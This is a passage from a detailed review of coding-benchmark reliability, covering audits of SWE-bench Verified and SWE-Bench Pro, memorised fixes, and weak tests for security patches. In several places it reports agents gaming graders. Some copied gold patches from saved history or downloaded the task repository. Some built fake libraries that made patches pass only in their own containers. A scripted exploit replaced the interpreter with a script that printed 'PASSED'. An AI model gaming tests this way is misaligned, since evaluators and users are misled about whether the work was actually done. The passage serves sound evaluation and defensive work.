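|---|---|---|---|
| 18-task review (2025) | METR's researchers | Any of five kinds of problem, including missing tests and documentation | Only if the core function is wrong |
| Maintainer study (2026) | Maintainers of the project | The maintainer would request changes, with missing tests excused | For two of the three reasons, if the maintainer is right |
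| SWE-Gate | Tests | The repair breaks a requirement stated to the agent | Usually, if the test is right |
| FrontierCode | Tests, scripts and language models that apply maintainers' criteria | The patch fails a blocker | Not always |

A FrontierCode task shows that a patch can behave correctly and still not be mergeable. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place, which is a blocker under the maintainer's criteria. No test of present behaviour could detect the problem, and it would be odd to call the patch a false pass.

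A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Human code has the same problem to a lesser degree. While preparing its tasks, Cognition often found subtle edge cases in merged code, including one security hole, and its reference solutions differ from the merged version in 80% of tasks. Some of the agent patches and gold patches that METR's maintainers accepted may therefore be wrong.

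## Tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct fixes

Hidden tests also reject some correct patches, which lowers a model's solve rate. OpenAI's 2024 filter was meant to keep such tests out of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many remained and that models had memorised some of the fixes, and it stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

### An audit of the tasks that o3 kept failing

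The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and if any of them reported a problem, another team checked it. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. OpenAI published only percentages, but the numbers of tasks follow from them:

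| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of the code that the issue doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI at first used the word "wide" for tests that check features the issue doesn't mention. By July 2026 it was calling this problem "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the issue. Such a test would be fair if the issue had described the feature.

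The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a model repeatedly failed them. A model can fail repeatedly because a task is hard or because its tests are unfair, so this sample will contain far more unfair tests than a random one. If OpenAI's verdicts are right, at least 82 of the full 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. Nobody audited the 362 tasks outside the sample. Since o3 regularly passed those, it could meet their tests' requirements, but the tests may still reject correct patches that differ from o3's.

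Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that a smaller share of the benchmark, between 5% and 10%, was invalid. They based this on an inspection of 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judging 14 of the 40 invalid because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. They were deliberately strict, counting one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours while its tests also check negative minutes, which a careful programmer might well have handled anyway.

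Even so, they rejected only 35% of the tasks they inspected, while OpenAI rejected 59.4% of a larger group that o3 could sometimes solve. The number of reviewers may explain part of the difference. Six engineers are more likely than two to notice a flaw, but also more likely to object to something harmless. OpenAI's second team was presumably there to catch such mistaken objections.

A third estimate covers all 500 tasks, not just the hard ones. In *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis*, Vaughan (2026) describes PAIChecker, a tool that looks for tasks whose pull request doesn't match the issue. It found a mismatch in 68 tasks, or 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified. That is close to OpenAI's 16.4%, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily make the tests unfair. Vaughan's post is also somewhat careless. It says OpenAI found that 59% of "failed tests" were flawed, when the figure was 59% of a sample of hard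 tasks.

### Requirements that the agent cannot see

A hidden test can be fair even if it tries something that the issue doesn't mention. *Relic* (2026) separates hidden test cases, which are fair, from hidden requirements, which are not. If a specification asks for a program that reads all valid JSON data files, a benchmark can test it on any of them. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV, a benchmark that also tests a third format, YAML, adds a requirement missing from the specification.

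OpenAI's example of a test that is too strict, pylint-4551, has a requirement hidden in an import line. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that say what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable declared as `a: str`, the user wanted the diagram to show "something like `a : String`".

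The developers put part of their fix in a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name at the top. The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and an agent could reasonably choose another name or add the code to an existing function. If the agent's patch has no function with that name in that module, Python stops with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, even if the patch draws exactly the diagram that the user asked for.

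The other example, sympy-18199, involves features that the issue doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when *a* is a multiple of *p*. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the remainder of 17 × 17 is 0, so *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A short check for this case would fix the reported bug.

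The pull request also fixed two other issues and, according to its summary, added support for composite moduli, meaning values of *p* that are not prime. Handling these is a much bigger job. A number has at most two square roots modulo *p* if *p* is prime, but if *p* is 15, the number 4 has four (2, 7, 8 and 13), because a root can leave either of two remainders when divided by 3 and either of two when divided by 5. The agent reads only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug described to them but failed the tests for the other two.

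The makers of newer benchmarks look for such tests before release. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), reviewers had to check that any reasonable fix would pass. They objected to one test because it imports `_r_quote`, a helper function that the developers' fix happened to introduce. Another test requires a program to report version numbers as pairs, so an equally correct fix that turned 2.18.1 into (2, 18, 1) would fail.

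*Longtail-SWE* (2026) shows that a correct patch can fail because the test is wrong. One task required a function to accept descriptions as binaries, one of two ways to store text. The function already accepted the other, charlists. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the task three times, and each patch added support for binaries and kept support for charlists. All three failed a charlist check that enforced a constraint the task had not stated. After the benchmark's makers repaired the tests, the same three patches passed.

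### Telling the agent which names to use

One way to measure the cost of unstated names is to reveal them and see how many more tasks agents solve. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a paper from a project at IBM, did this with a rule called DefUse for picking out the names that matter. Let ΔC be what the developers' fix adds to the code and ΔT what it adds to the tests. The rule selects

(names defined in ΔC and used in ΔT) ∪ (names defined in ΔT and used in ΔC).

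In the pylint task, the fix defines `get_annotation` and the tests use it, so the rule would select it. If the fix also contained a new function that only other code called, the rule would leave it out, because an agent could rename or omit that function without affecting any test. The second half of the rule covers the reverse case, such as a test that builds an input with a newly named field the code must read.

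The researchers ran three models on 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that contained at least one such name. In one condition, the agents received no hints. In another, they received only the names. In a third, they received each name's full declaration, which adds whether it is a function, class or variable, the file it belongs in and, for a function, the inputs it takes. Each model attempted each task once per condition:

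| Model | No hints | Names only | Full declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 38 (55.9%) | 37 (54.4%) | 50 (73.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 (10.3%) | 15 (22.1%) | 20 (29.4%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 (2.9%) | 7 (10.3%) | 10 (14.7%) |

All three models solved more tasks when given the declarations, which don't specify how the code should work. This suggests that some of their failures came from missing information about what the tests would call and where. Names alone made no difference for GPT 5.6 Luna, so the location or the inputs seem to have mattered more for it than the name.

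The size of the effect is uncertain. When the agents received the same declarations plus a description of how each piece of code should behave, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 39 tasks, 11 fewer than with the declarations alone. Either the descriptions, which another language model had written, caused the drop, or results vary by that much between runs. If the drop was due to chance, most of Luna's gain of 12 tasks could be too. The result is more convincing for the three models together than for any one of them.

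A hint can also reveal too much and give away the solution. One task asks for a function that finds a suitable language setting for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The declaration gives the function's name, its file and its two inputs. The full hint, 13 times as long, also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek solved 29.4% of the 68 tasks when given declarations and 72.1% when also given full descriptions. Part of the increase probably came from requirements the agent needed to know, and part from answers it was supposed to work out. Longtail-SWE blanked out parts of the description in 56 of its 202 tasks because they gave away the implementation.

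*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* argues that DefUse catches every name that could cause a false fail. This is plausible, but the paper goes too far when it states that tests reject working patches only because of the identifiers they refer to. Tests can also require exact wording, as in the scikit-learn task, where the hidden test required a particular deprecation warning. DefUse would also miss that the SymPy tests cover two extra issues, since those tests can call a function that already exists.

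Finding these cases requires comparing the tests with the issue text, which language models don't do reliably. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example from the original SWE-bench, django-15869. The issue is a request to retire the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`, but the test requires a warning whose exact wording isn't in the issue. Human reviewers judged the tests inadequate, but a language model judged them adequate.

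The paper proposes a tool named ExLabel, which draws general lessons from tasks that people have already labelled and applies them to new ones. Using a lesson about tests that require unstated details, it judged the Django task correctly. On average, though, it flagged 15.1% of the test suites that people considered sound. The paper describes the human labels as measuring whether tests are thorough enough to catch wrong patches, but the labels for the Python tasks come from OpenAI's 2024 review, which mainly checked whether tests would reject valid solutions. ExLabel's results on those tasks are therefore better evidence about false fails than about false passes.

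### Passing from memory

If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't reveal, a pass on that task is also suspect, because the agent must have obtained the detail somewhere else. OpenAI began to suspect its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

In the task django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 was given the code from before the parameter was added, but wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. The developers added it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

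An agent with the same programming skill but no knowledge of later Django versions could have written an equally good fix, chosen a different name in the code, and failed the hidden tests. On such a task, a model that remembers more has an advantage. It would lose that advantage on a company's private code, because it has never seen the next version.

The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's solve rate. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI therefore had good reason to doubt that small improvements on the benchmark still reflected better programming. But it gives details for only one of the 31 tasks, and a model could pass the others without relying on memory.

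Some names are easy to guess. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* used a language model to rate how hard it would be to find each hidden name without the developers' solution. A 0 means that the issue states the name, 1 that the agent can find it in the repository, 2 that convention narrows it down, and 3 that the developer chose it freely. The average was 1.88. A good programmer who follows the project's habits will often choose the same name as the developers, and OpenAI concedes that some models might guess `get_annotation`. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 38 of the 68 tasks with no hints, but the experiment can't distinguish guessing from remembering.

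According to Vaughan, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It failed only 19 tasks, so it must have passed at least 63 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Either the model memorized or guessed many unstated details, or OpenAI's engineers overestimated how hard some of the tasks were. Probably both are partly true. Either way, the score can't be taken as the share of issues the model would solve from the description alone.

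Independent evidence suggests that models have seen the solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the issue text or the gold patch for some tasks, though OpenAI doesn't say for how many. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite an earlier count in which 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified appeared in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model.

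A model can remember a fix and still reproduce it incorrectly. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2 produced "the exact gold patch" for a Django task about logins, but the answer OpenAI published has the right new lines in the wrong place. The fix makes Django stop early if the username or password is missing. The developers put this check after the code that looks for the username under a custom field, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that code, so Django's standard login check would reject users who supplied their name through the custom field. The model remembered which condition to check, but it would still have needed to understand the surrounding code to put the check in the right place.

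### Why METR found only one false fail

OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with METR's small check, in which maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues (3.7%).

OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted issues on which the tests had actually rejected one. Unfair tests still reject many bad patches. For example, a model that fails the SymPy task may also have got the missing zero wrong.

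The samples differ too. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, which leaves out most ordinary mistakes. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check, and its models included one from mid-2024 that failed many fair tasks. METR's three projects did not include pylint, SymPy or Django, so its sample could not have contained the tasks from those projects described above.

A rough calculation shows that the figures are compatible. METR's five models failed about 42% of their tasks on average, which would be about 212 of the full 500. Even if those 212 included all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, the flawed tasks would make up only 39% of the failures. A rate of 3.7% would then mean that about one in ten failing patches on flawed tasks was good enough to merge. At 19%, the highest rate that such a small sample allows, about half would be.

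One in ten may be an underestimate. The maintainers accepted only about 39% of the agents' patches that passed the tests, partly because they also judged code quality. If they held the failing patches to the same standard, they would have rejected many that fixed the reported bug, and METR would have counted those test failures as correct.

METR's result therefore gives some support to the assumption behind its own estimate, that few mergeable patches fail the tests. It is much weaker evidence that the tests are fair to patches that only do what the issue asks. OpenAI's audit is a better guide to that question, although it identifies unfair tests without counting how many correct patches they reject. Counting them would require judging a random sample of failing patches from all 12 projects, each against its issue.

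## The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it encouraged other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer tasks. In July OpenAI withdrew that advice after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scale AI released a repaired version in October, and the best agents solve nearly all of it. The repair removed many of the problems that made correct patches fail, but it did much less about tests that accept wrong patches.

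### Longer tasks and fuller instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The team released 731 of these, from 11 open-source projects, and kept the rest private. The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. The team expected the licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code.

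SWE-Bench Pro leaves out small edits. Its average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines.

The hidden tests still come from the developers' own work. Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature and also changed the tests. Commits often come with little explanation, so people wrote an instruction for each task in up to three parts:

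- The problem statement describes what is wrong or missing, in the style of a GitHub issue.
- The requirements give details that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement quotes the message.
- The interface lists the classes and functions that the tests call by name.

These additions address the false fails that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. In the pylint task, for example, an interface section would have told agents to name their function `get_annotation`. Reviewers also dropped fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the instruction, though dropping tests can't make a weak test set stricter. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that some correct solutions might still fail, and that so much added detail might make the tasks too prescriptive.

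### Why scores rose so fast

GPT-5 had the best score in the original paper, 23.3% on the public tasks. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, according to OpenAI. Better models account for only part of that rise.

Some of the rise in scores came from more generous settings. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks in the paper but 42.7% in later runs on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which had no cost limit and allowed 250 turns instead of 200. GPT-5 rose to 36.3%. Deng and colleagues found that 63% of the failed GPT-5 runs they classified in the original experiment had ended without a submitted patch, nearly always because of trouble with the tools. The low early scores were therefore partly due to the agent setup.

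Some agents also copied the developers' fix. The public tasks come from GitHub projects, where anyone can read the fix, and some copies of the projects given to agents contained it in their saved history. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the repaired version, describes a leading model that copied the gold patch word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. A copied gold patch is presumably correct, so it isn't a false pass, but it doesn't show that the agent could have written it.

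### OpenAI's audit

The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, criticized the benchmark's tests based on an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit relied on Claude's analyses, so its overall verdict is weak evidence, but its examples are specific. One task asks the programmer to let people register on the forum software NodeBB with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

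Another task, from the software tool flipt, has a test that is wrong. The operator `isnotoneof` should return true if a value is missing from a list. The developers had accidentally made it behave like its opposite, `isoneof`, and corrected this only later. The hidden test checks the number 3 against a list that doesn't contain it and expects "false", so a correct patch fails and a patch that repeats the developers' mistake passes.

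OpenAI's own audit had three parts:

1. An automatic filter read each task's instruction and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks.
2. Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task several times. They could run tests and check whether the surrounding code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
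3. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks, or 1,430 reviews in all. They formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. By their count, 249 tasks were broken (34.1%).

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. Three cause false fails: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, and misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI had already found the first two in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. The fourth type is low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch can pass.

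The agents judged low coverage to be the main flaw in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). This was the largest difference between the two reviews. The engineers more often found several flaws in one task, so the agents may have noticed a strict test and overlooked the low coverage in the same task.

Even 9.4% is probably too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are good evidence of unfair tests but not of lenient ones, because a wrong patch that passes is not recorded as a failure. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter let through. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. That share may be too high, but there could still be many more weak tests than OpenAI found.

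As on SWE-bench Verified, the top score is hard to reconcile with the audit. The top-scoring model solved 80.3% of the tasks and so failed only 144. By the agents' count, 170 tasks had one of the three flaws that cause false fails, so the model must have passed at least 26 of those.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models, rather than adapt from old pull requests. It did not recommend another existing benchmark as a replacement.

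### Three rounds of repair

Several teams independently cleaned up the benchmark. In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) excluded 113 tasks with publicly reported faults and tracked their model's training on the remaining 618. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 tasks and blocked access to the published fixes. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes then became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes. Scores reported for "SWE-Bench Pro" can therefore come from quite different versions of the benchmark.

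Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, made the most extensive repair. They began by defining a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. The repair took three rounds and a final review.

The first round repaired the containers for 40 tasks. A container is an isolated copy of the project and the software it needs. In these tasks, the gold patch included files that belonged with the tests, or the instruction lacked the standard layout.

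In the second round, an automatic audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised the tasks' instructions to match the tests and reran the audit until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Dan and colleagues also removed the projects' version history, cut off the agents' internet access and set the grading software to undo any changes an agent made to the tests.

The third round used two audits. In the first, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the gold patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two agent setups, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit added 39 tasks, for a total of 200.

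A task from the security scanner vuls shows why the second audit was useful. The scanner lists the applications on a Mac, and the instruction told agents to use the name of an application's folder if they couldn't read its proper name. Two of the agent setups did this and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending, a step the instruction didn't mention. A reviewer could easily miss this mismatch until an agent had followed the instruction and failed.

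Twenty-three contracted engineers then decided whether each flag was justified, citing the line that supported their decision. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged because the instruction allegedly gave away the solution. If an instruction was at fault, the engineers added the behaviour that the tests required, but not how the gold patch achieved it. They did not rewrite instructions to fit wrong tests, and they discarded any task whose repair required changing its tests.

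Dan and colleagues validated each repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, solve the task from the new instruction. They kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stricter check than asking someone whether the instruction looks clear, because a missing detail will usually make the attempt fail. But each success shows only that one careful reader could pass, so the tests could still reject another correct solution or accept a wrong one.

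The final review covered the whole set and changed another 340 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 | False fails |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False fails |
| Faulty grading software or container | 228 | 19 | Mostly false fails |
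| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | False passes |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | An easier task |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** | |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But in 223 of them Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example to stop a script from running a project's entire test suite. Without those tasks and the 21 in the "other" row, 236 remain, or 32% of the benchmark, which is between OpenAI's two counts. The audits found roughly similar numbers of tasks with a substantial fault, though they may not have picked the same tasks.

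### Weak tests that the repair could miss

Dan and colleagues found insufficient tests in 34 tasks. In one flipt task, developers had added a cache, which stores results so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests covered only cases where the cache reports an error, so a patch could pass even if its cache never stored anything.

The engineers wrote no new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks in which they noticed weak tests and added a single check to the other. They did not search systematically for other weak tests, as SWE-ABS did. In the third round, the first audit could find an untested feature only by reading, and the second examined only failures. Finally, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold patch passes all 642 remaining tasks and that an empty patch fails them all, which is an easier test of the graders than a half-finished patch would be.

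*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that removes one hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) from a gold patch and runs the tests on what is left. The audit covered 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, and the incomplete patch passed all the tests in 36 of them. Some of the missing hunks may not have affected the program's behaviour, so 36 is an upper limit on the false passes found this way.

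DeepSWE is close to what OpenAI asked for. According to Epoch AI, its tasks are written from scratch, and each has a hand-written grading program that checks what the software does, not how the code is written. Such tests can avoid many false fails, but their writers can still forget to check part of a change.

### Repairing the grading system

Many of the other faults were in the software that runs the tests. In 47 tasks, it attributed results to the wrong test file and lost some failures. With some small Python test files, it launched as many as 128 parallel processes and crashed without running a test.

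In another flipt task, every correct patch has to update a settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading software could not apply the tests' changes on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts made it fail 44 runs in total by Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3. The new software first restores every file that the hidden tests change, which eliminated the problem.

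The old system ran the tests in the container where the agent had been working, so it could also pass an agent that had solved nothing. Dan and colleagues showed this with a scripted agent that got full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED".

Real agents exploited the same gap, though less crudely. When some couldn't download a library their patch needed, they built a fake one outside the patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and the models Claude Opus 5 and Inkling did it too. Their patches passed in the agents' own containers but failed without the fake library. The new system copies only the patch into a fresh container and runs the tests there.

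During a run, agents can now connect only to their model's server. When Claude Opus 5 had open internet access, it downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs.

### Scores on the repaired version

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
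| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The paper has no table comparing the same systems on both versions, so it doesn't show how the ranking changed or how much of the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% came from fairer tasks rather than newer models. Some repairs did matter a great deal. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every agent setup tried on the first version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

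Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks from those that at least two of five model families had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks eighth on the full set but ties for fourth on the hard tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from seventh to ninth. Each hard task is worth about two points, so most of the smaller differences mean little. Gemini's drop is too large to explain this way, but the 50-minute time limit may have contributed to it. Thirteen of Gemini's roughly 33 failures on the full set came in runs that reached the limit.

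Selecting tasks that models fail also selects for faulty tasks, as happened in OpenAI's February audit. Dan and colleagues chose 51 hard tasks and then edited the instructions of 39 of them (76%). Across the whole repaired benchmark, they edited the instructions of about 26% of tasks.

The search for faults may also have helped some models more than others. The audit of failed runs used only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it could catch a test that unfairly rejected a patch by either model, but a test that was unfair only to Gemini was more likely to be missed. This audit added just 39 of the 200 flagged tasks, so the effect is probably small. But the top scores are also close, with Claude Opus 5 leading Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.3 points, or two tasks.

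Dan and colleagues conclude that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks on a correctly graded benchmark. At least one system passes each task, which is good evidence that correct patches now pass. The evidence that wrong patches fail is much weaker, so Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% is better read as an upper limit on the share of tasks it solved correctly.

The paper names two other weaknesses that remain. Models may have memorised the fixes during training, since the public projects are older than the models. An agent could also put a fake library inside its patch, and a fresh container wouldn't expose it, so someone has to inspect the patches. The repaired benchmark also can't reliably rank the best four systems, even with its hard tasks.

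### The cost of repairing a larger benchmark

The 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, which is about two hours for each of the 200 flagged tasks, or 33 minutes for each of the original 731. At the same rate per original task, the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench would take about 1,270 hours, and a benchmark of 10,000 tasks would take about 5,500, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could easily pay for that much work, but many university groups could not.

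The full audit and repair probably took more than 404 hours, since Dan and colleagues give that figure for judging the flags in the third round. Engineers had already revised many of the 387 tasks flagged in the second round, and the final review changed 340 more. It is unclear whether the 404 hours include the blind re-implementations, which could take a long time because the average gold patch is over 100 lines. Dan and colleagues expect new faults to surface as agents improve, so some of this work will have to be repeated.

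Discarding tasks takes less work than writing better tests, and a large benchmark would still have plenty left. SWE-Bench Pro lost 12% of its tasks, and a benchmark of 10,000 tasks that lost the same share would keep 8,800. But someone has to notice that a task's tests are weak before discarding it, and the method used here is poor at that. Removing one hunk from a gold patch and running the tests on the result would find some weak tests automatically. When the tests still pass, engineers would only need to check whether the missing hunk mattered.

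Reviewing a random sample could be enough to estimate a large benchmark's error rate. If about 30% of the tasks are faulty, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 320 tasks, because 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 323. At two hours each, that is roughly 650 hours, whether the benchmark has 5,000 tasks or 50,000. The sample would show how far to trust an overall solve rate. It wouldn't identify the faulty tasks outside the sample, so a developer who trains a model on the whole benchmark would still train it on wrong results from those tasks.

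## Security patches that pass their tests but leave the flaw

Benchmarks of security repair often use a cruder test than SWE-bench does. The grading software replays an input known to crash the program, and a patch passes if the crash is gone. Three studies from 2026 added stricter checks, and on average, between a third and nearly half of the patches that stopped the crash failed them.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit, for example to take over a computer. People who report one usually attach a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. In C and C++ programs, the bug is often a memory error, meaning the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Such errors don't always cause a visible crash, so testers use a sanitizer, a tool that halts the program at the first memory error and gives the crash stack, a list of the functions that were running.

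### Why one crashing input proves little

A SWE-bench test usually checks what a function returns. Replaying a crashing input checks only that the program doesn't crash, and a patch can prevent the crash by rejecting the input or removing the feature. The input also reaches the flaw by only one path, so a patch that blocks that path will pass even if other inputs still reach the flaw.

The test often isn't hidden, either. SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, gives agents the input that triggers each vulnerability and the sanitizer's report. An agent can revise its patch until the crash stops, much as GenProg searched for patches that passed its tests.

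*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a SEC-bench patch for mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then executes them. If a function call has many arguments (the values passed to the function), the translator should pack them into a list, but because of a wrong limit it sometimes didn't. The code that executes the instructions then treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong memory.

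The developers corrected the limit in the translator. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to make sure the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls to another function still caused memory errors. If the first argument was a list, the check passed and the program silently computed its answer from the wrong arguments.

Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. For 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions on the crash stack. In 64% of these tasks, OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack and still passed. Such a patch can be correct, so the figure doesn't show how many were wrong, but it is a reason to doubt the agent's 97.3% solve rate on the benchmark.

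### The study reported in October 2026

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, on the news site Help Net Security, that a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash failed tests by the projects' own maintainers. The figure comes from a Northwestern University study by Le, Shi and Xing (2026), *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*.

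They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, all with fixes that had come with new tests. Each patch by an agent went through four checks:

1. The project has to build with the patch.
2. The grading software replays the triggering input ten times, since some bugs appear only occasionally, and no run may crash.
3. The project's existing tests have to pass.
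4. The tests that the developers added with their own fix have to pass.

In the main comparison, three Claude models each attempted every bug once, without seeing the triggering input:

| Model | Bugs whose crash the patch stopped | Of these, failed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 38 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 41 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 33 (32.7%) |

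The existing tests caught very little, since each model passed them on at least 94.6% of the bugs.

The developers' new tests are the kind that SWE-bench uses as its hidden tests, so the study shows that a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches would have failed an ordinary hidden test. But such a test can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests may be incomplete or too narrow. They recommend treating the pass rate as a lower bound on the patches' quality, but that is only right if the tests never accept a wrong patch.

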